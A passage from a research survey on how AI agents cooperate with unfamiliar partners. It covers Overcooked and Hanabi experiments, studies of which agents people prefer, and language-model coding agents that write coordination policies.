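
GAMMA improved on every simulated pool in both kitchens, although the gain over Maximum Entropy in Counter Circuit was not significant (p = 0.64). With human games alone, it raised scores in one kitchen and lowered them in the other. Some of the other p-values are as implausibly small as those in the GOAT study, so the sizes of the differences are again more informative than the p-values.

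Comparing the two GAMMA agents that used Maximum Entropy partners shows most clearly what the human recordings add. Adding recordings raised the score by 10 points in Counter Circuit and by 5 in Multi-Strategy Counter, though the 5-point gain is within the statistical uncertainty. In Multi-Strategy Counter, the agent trained with both simulated partners and human recordings was also not significantly better than one trained with a simple imitation of people (p = 0.43).

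That simple imitation did better than all three simulated pools in Multi-Strategy Counter but worse than two of them in Counter Circuit. Human data may be most useful where a simulated pool lacks something people commonly do. The CoMeDi pool, for example, had no partners who used tomatoes. An onion cook and a tomato cook can ruin a pot together, and CoMeDi's mixed-play training discourages such combinations. GAMMA could not make up for this gap, and its agent trained on CoMeDi games never learned to use tomatoes.

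These results also differ from those of Strouse and colleagues, whose Fictitious Co-Play agent did better with people than an agent trained with a model of human play. Liang and colleagues found the reverse in both kitchens. Their Fictitious Co-Play pool had 24 partners instead of 96, which may explain part of the difference.

Adjusting a model to a small set of recordings can also make the agent worse. In an earlier round of tests with people, Liang and colleagues adjusted the entire generative model to the human games. The resulting agent scored 34 in Multi-Strategy Counter, compared with 104 when they adjusted only the decoder. They think the full model had learned too much from the details of a few games, and they later found that increasing β mostly solved the problem.

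### Bots trained on 147,621 human games

Much more human data exists for Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues' Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge uses 147,621 human games to build its test bots but gives entrants only 3,079 of them, about 2%. Entrants therefore have to develop their agents with little human data or none.

Bots trained only to imitate people were fragile. In three-player games with copies of themselves, they scored zero about 71% of the time. Further reinforcement learning cut this to about 0.3%. To check that the improved bots still played like people, the researchers tested them on unseen human games. The bots' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time in two-player games and about 43% in three-player games. The pure imitations matched somewhat more often, but the improved bots gave hints at nearly the same rate as people.

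All the recorded games follow the H-Group conventions, so the bots represent only one community of players, although its members combine the conventions in different ways. Dizdarević and colleagues also note that the bots still need testing in live games with people.

The trained policies scored as follows with the bots:

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
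| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to an imitation | Released sample | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | Released sample | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Imitation only | Released sample | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to an imitation | Full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |

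In the two-player game, off-belief learning used no human data and still beat every method that used the released sample of human games. But a best response to an imitation policy trained on the full collection scored even higher, so human data helps when there is enough of it. That comparison favours the method that used the full collection, because the test bots learned from the same games.

The challenge also asks entrants to predict people's moves in unseen games. The pure imitation made the best predictions of any entry but earned the lowest scores. The best response to an imitation predicted poorly in the two-player game but scored 19.41. Predicting what a person will do is therefore a different skill from choosing a good reply.

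Agents built on human data have also done well with real players. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two such agents and human experts with over 500 hours of experience each played two-player Hanabi with a varied group of strangers. Random usernames and artificial pauses helped hide which players were programs. Both agents scored higher overall than the experts. The agents tended to do better than the experts with less experienced partners, but the experts had a clear lead when they played with other experts. Each group played only a few games, so these differences are uncertain. Advanced players tend to play with people they know, and even they seem to find it hard to cooperate with strangers.

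### When people dislike a partner that scores well

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues asked whether people prefer agents that score well with strangers. They compared an other-play agent, the best learned agent in cross-play at the time, with SmartBot, a program that follows handwritten rules. They expected the learned agent to score higher and people to like it more. Each of the 29 participants played three games with each agent, in varying order, without knowing which was which.

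The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it more reliable, felt that it understood them better and considered it the better Hanabi player. The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced judged the other-play agent much more harshly than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same.

Three participants gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference even though their total scores were much higher with the other-play agent. Each of them had reached 24 of a possible 25 points in at least one game with the other-play agent.

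The other-play agent may have seemed worse because it is designed for a partner that also trained to play with strangers, whereas SmartBot, the rule-based agent, uses common human conventions. One participant complained of the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, an article about the study, another participant called SmartBot dumb but workable. Some people reported a low mental workload with the other-play agent only because they had given up on working with it.

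The larger study that Siu and colleagues published in 2025 shows that people don't reject learned agents in general. Agents trained with off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings. SmartBot and the other-play agent received similar ratings, unlike in the 2021 study. The 2021 participants included an unusually large share of experienced players, which may explain the difference.

Participants in the 2025 study earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to value a partner who helped them score. But the correlation between team score and teamwork rating was only 0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random, which means scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

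Obvious mistakes seem to matter more than their effect on the score would suggest. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent had information showing that the card could not be played. Siu and colleagues estimate that an agent's rating falls by 9 points on a 35-point scale when the share of its moves that discard known playable cards rises by one percentage point. This estimate is uncertain because the seven agents behind it differed by only about half a percentage point in how often they did this.

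Avoiding every move that looks wrong could also rule out good moves whose benefits come later. The agent could instead explain its decisions. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, told MIT that explanations might make people trust the agent even if it kept making the same decisions, but the 2021 study did not test this.

### What a difference between score and preference means

In Distant Tomato, an agent that insists on onions may be pursuing the highest score, but it is a poor assistant to someone who wants to cook tomatoes. Because the score and the person's wishes can conflict, Yu and colleagues treat people's feedback as their main measure.

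In other cases, the score doesn't show how much the person is making up for a weak agent, as in Carroll and colleagues' experiments. Liang and colleagues therefore collected ratings, which can show that the person found the agent frustrating.

Ratings can be misleading too. In Counter Circuit, people rated the directly trained CoMeDi agent highly, although it scored 56.9, compared with 76.2 for the Maximum Entropy agent. When the result of the task matters, an agent needs to perform well as well as be pleasant to work with. But a high score in an experiment is of little use if people lose patience with the agent and are free to stop using it.

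The two measures often agree, as they did when Kang and colleagues tested State-Blocked Coordination with people and Zhang and colleagues tested Cross-Environment Co-Play. But ratings from different studies are hard to compare because researchers often ask different questions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two standard questionnaires. One measures how cooperative people found their partner during a single task. The other measures whether they felt part of a team, including whether they themselves contributed and supported their partner. In three studies with 409 people, covering a cooperative card game, a language model and a decision-support system, both questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones. Attig and colleagues also wrote versions for human partners, so researchers can compare an agent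 with a person as well as with other agents.

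## Can language models cooperate with strangers without partner training?

An agent can learn what people tend to do from recordings of human games. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it may know enough about how others behave to cooperate without practising with partners. PopGen used that knowledge to write training partners for a network. A language model can also act as the cooperator, either by choosing every move or by writing a policy as program code.

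Hayler and colleagues tried both with models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used small games that each isolate one difficulty of coordination. They told the models that the partner would be developed independently and asked for high cross-play scores. Models that wrote code had one attempt and couldn't test their code.

### Private codes in simple games

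The models did badly even in the cat-and-dog game, where the best plan for strangers is to ignore the light and spend points to show Bob the animal, for a net gain of 5 points. Five models wrote policies that averaged 9.75 points in self-play, 2.41 with other policies by the same model, and −0.51 with policies by other models. Almost all the policies used the light as a code for the animal, but the codes did not match from one policy to another.

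Models that chose their moves directly made the same mistake. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that neither meaning of the light was inherently preferable, but still turned it on for a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that a light naturally warns of a dog.

Many of the written policies relied on putting the words in order. Some matched the cat to "light on" because "cat" comes before "dog" in the alphabet. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, and matched the cat to "off". A German description would reverse the animals, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Ordering did produce agreement in another signalling game, where the best plan without a code earns 8 out of 10. Policies from different models averaged 9.53 in that game because nearly all of them matched the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2.

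Hayler and colleagues then gave every model the same short text, which told it to reject any signal that an equivalent one could replace. In the cat-and-dog game, this raised the average score between different models' policies from −0.51 to 4.46. Developers could agree on such a text in advance, just as the original definition of zero-shot coordination lets them agree on a training method. But the text can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round signalling game, which has enough rounds to establish a code, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 83 to 50 because it took the safe option in every round.

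More capable models were not reliably better. As Alice, GPT-5.2 paid to reveal the animal about 75% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so at most 11% of the time. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 0% to 74% when the researchers let it reason for longer.

Other studies of models that choose their own moves also give mixed results. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents running the same model had to settle conflicts without discussion, mostly when more than one agent sought the same goal. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed in the first round on more than 90% of conflicts. On the hardest tasks in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.5% for coordination, about the same as networks trained for a billion steps (17.6%). A language-model agent in *NestRL* (2026) succeeded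 in every game with partners that never adapted. With adaptive partners, it succeeded in 89% of games when the players had the same capabilities, but in 33% when their capabilities differed.

### Policies that a model writes and tests alone

Chirra and colleagues returned to written policies in November 2026, with newer models and a chance to revise. They used coding agents, which are language models with standard tools for editing files and running programs. Each run works as follows:

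1. The model receives the rules of the game, a template for the policy and a simulator. It can run the simulator but not read its source code, and it has no internet access.
2. It writes a policy and tests it in self-play.
3. It records what it tried and what happened, then revises the policy. It can continue for up to two hours.
4. It submits the version it considers most likely to work with independently written partners, even if another version scored higher in self-play.

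The submitted policy then runs as an ordinary program, without the language model. Each model completed six runs per game, and no run could access another's files or results. The researchers also worded the instructions differently each time, so policies could not agree merely because their prompts were identical.

Every version of the instructions still included a warning against private conventions, similar to the text that helped in the cat-and-dog game. That warning may explain part of the improvement over the earlier study.

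In Demo Cook Simple, the first of the Overcooked V2 kitchens in the results, inter-seed cross-play scores ranged from 174 to 197, while the best earlier method scored 112. The coding agents also had the highest scores in the other five kitchens:

| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
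| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 83 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 7 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |

The largest gains came in the Test-Time kitchens, where the cooks have to work out a code during the game. In one policy that GPT-6 Astra wrote, the cook who can see the recipe places a marker and watches which ingredient the partner adds to the pot. That cook reuses signals that worked and tries others if the partner does nothing. If the marker changes while a soup is under way, the partner's half of the program treats the change as a correction and can put the unwanted soup aside. Both players can therefore adjust to each other, which a cooperator trained only with frozen partners has no incentive to learn.

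Smaller models did much worse in these kitchens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 8 in Test-Time Simple and 4 in Test-Time Wide.

To measure how much revision helped, Chirra and colleagues also had three models write policies in a single attempt, as in the earlier study. GPT-6 Astra's untested policies beat the best trained networks in nine of ten settings, the exception being Hanabi. Across the three models and ten settings, revised policies beat single attempts in 25 of 30 comparisons. In Demo Cook Simple, for example, revision raised Astra's cross-play score from 151 to 191. Better models and the chance to test policies therefore both seem to matter.

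### Yokai and policies from different companies

Yokai is a cooperative card game in which players secretly inspect face-down cards, move them and leave hints. They try to group the cards by colour, and must decide when to end the game without turning the cards over. Players can learn from a partner's moves. For example, if a partner inspects two cards and then puts them side by side, the cards are probably the same colour.

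Chirra and colleagues tested three versions. With "perfect memory", the game keeps showing players the cards they have already inspected. These are the inter-seed cross-play scores:

| Version | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
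| 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Astra and Fable did better than pairs of people, who averaged 5.7 in the version with nine cards and imperfect memory. The comparison is rough because it comes from 25 games and because a program can store every card it sees, while a person has to remember them.

Policies from different companies' models also cooperated with each other. In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, their cross-play scores exceeded the best scores that earlier methods achieved between their own runs. GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic tended to make the best pair. Some other pairs scored clearly below their self-play level.

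### Human conventions in words

In two-player Hanabi, the written policies scored lower than trained networks. The best networks score above 24 in both self-play and inter-seed cross-play, while the four models' policies averaged 19.7 to 21.9 in self-play and 18.7 to 19.5 in inter-seed cross-play. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that draws the right conclusions from a long history of hints and plays.

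A different advantage of code is that the model can base it on written conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues earlier gave a language model the basic H-Group conventions and had it choose every move, so the model had to run throughout the game. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents the same level of the conventions, with worked examples, and had them write a program instead.

They also combined the written policies with trained networks. In this hybrid method, a network p trains in self-play and also learns to imitate the program. Training maximizes

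J(p, p) + λ E[log p(a\* | h)]

where a\* is the action the program would choose after history h. The first term rewards playing well with a copy. The second rewards giving high probability to the program's choice, and its weight λ was 0.2. The network can therefore depart from the program where the gain in score is large enough. The training also used a larger entropy bonus.

The results for the two strongest models were:

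| Policy | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, rules only | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid using Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
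| Hybrid using Fable's program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The conventions greatly improved scores with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows them strictly. They made little difference with the bots trained on human games, and Fable's average with those bots fell by about a point. People combine the conventions in different ways, so a program that applies only the basic level may misread some of their moves.

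In three-player games, Astra's policies also learned the finesse from the conventions. With the conventions, they gave the necessary hint in 43% of their opportunities, compared with 0.35% without them, and in 32% both players then made the intended plays.

Weaker models could not use the same instructions well. GPT-5.5's self-play average fell from 16.76 to 11.40 when it received the conventions, and GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 13.82 to 1.54.

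The hybrids scored almost as high as the best trained networks in self-play and inter-seed cross-play, and higher than any other tested policy with both kinds of bot. With the Will-Hanabi bot, they exceeded the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Their advantage over the written programs disappeared in larger games. With five players, the hybrid using Astra's program averaged 20.03 with the Will-Hanabi bot, compared with 20.91 for the program alone.

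### What happens when the goal is self-play

Chirra and colleagues also changed the goal while keeping the models, tools and time limit the same. In one condition, the models tried to maximize their score with unknown partners, as before. In the other, they tried to maximize only their self-play score, and the researchers kept the policy that scored highest.

Stronger models got higher cross-play scores when the goal was to work with strangers. When the goal was self-play, they got higher self-play scores, but the gap between self-play and cross-play also grew because their skill helped them find specialized conventions that a stranger would not know. Greater ability therefore helps with strangers only if the model is aiming to work with them, and a developer who asks for the highest score in testing may get a policy that fails with new partners.

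### Are language models strangers to each other?

Separate runs of a coding agent share no files, but they start from the same language model. Models from different companies have also probably learned from much of the same public text. Such agents may agree because their training overlaps, rather than because they could cooperate with a partner trained differently.

Hu and colleagues defined zero-shot coordination to exclude such help. People who lose each other in New York can guess where to meet because they know which places are famous. In their definition, the players share no such knowledge, and the names of actions mean nothing to them. Language models read a description in words, so they can use the names, as they did when they matched A and C to 1 and 2.

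Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested how well shared background helps language models coordinate. They gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions on which players succeed only by choosing the same answer, and compared them with people who answered the same questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the instructions explicitly asked for coordination, the models in the main comparison were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models tended to choose options in the middle, while people used a wider range of cues, some of them cultural. Models from the same family agreed more often than mixed groups did. Asking the models to choose the most culturally relevant option raised mixed groups to the human level or above.

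*For Your Eyes Only* (2026) also found a family effect. One copy of a model had to write a message that would let another copy identify a target word. Most models could do this to some extent, but pairs of different models did consistently worse. Shared training can therefore help two models coordinate without preparing either for a partner trained differently.

To check whether the coding agents remembered the benchmarks, Chirra and colleagues questioned the models about them. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, explain their coordination problems or draw their layouts, but its policies beat every earlier method in all six. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six kitchens but could not draw any of them exactly. These answers make it unlikely that Astra was copying a remembered solution, but they don't rule out more general shared habits, such as associating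 the first recipe with the left side.

The researchers also designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. In cross-play, policies written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 66 in Block Grid and 77 in Pipeline Cook, while networks trained by ordinary self-play averaged 31 and 36. The trained networks scored higher than Astra's policies in Block Grid self-play, 90 to 74, so the written policies' advantage there came from compatibility, not greater skill. The models cannot have seen these kitchens before, but two models could still make the same assumptions about a new kitchen.

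Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge may help, but reply that people also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean when they cooperate with strangers. Someone who sees a partner holding an onion next to a pot, for example, already has some idea of what the partner wants. This is a good answer if the goal is useful cooperation. But it makes the scores evidence that agents with a similar background can cooperate without practice, which is an easier problem than the one Hu and colleagues posed.

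The Hanabi bots are a better test of play with partners of a different origin, because neither a language model nor its policies produced them. Even without the H-Group conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's policies averaged 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot, while none of the trained networks in the comparison reached 6. However, the models already scored 83% to 89% on questions about the basic H-Group conventions and 42% to 75% on worked examples. Fable's policies may therefore reflect prior knowledge of those conventions rather than a way of playing that suits any partner.

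### Varied partners as a test

The coding agents reached high cross-play scores without training against a partner pool, so a pool is not the only route to compatible policies. Their lead in Overcooked V2 is weaker evidence of how well a good pool would work. Besides Fictitious Co-Play, Chirra and colleagues tested Maximum Entropy training and GAMMA. Outside Grounded Coordination Ring, both methods averaged at most 13 in self-play and 11 in cross-play in every kitchen, except that GAMMA scored 24 in self-play in Test-Time Wide. Most of these scores are below the value of a single soup, so the agents trained with these methods had hardly learned the task.

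In at least one run, a coding agent also used varied partners. In Test-Time Simple, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several alternative partners to test its policy. Some could not read a signal that used two markers, so Fable added a rule to change the signal if the pot stayed empty or received the wrong ingredient. It then tested the new version with partners that moved at half speed, to check that the policy didn't mistake a slow partner for one that couldn't read the signal. One partner, which signalled by the number of markers, remained incompatible.

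Fable used these partners to find faults, whereas a cooperator in the usual two-stage method learns from thousands of games with its pool. The limitation is similar, because the partners differed only in ways the model came up with. Chirra and colleagues tested the written policies in Overcooked V2 only with other written policies. Games with people or with competent networks trained by other methods would show whether the policies can also adapt to partners who don't share a language model's assumptions.
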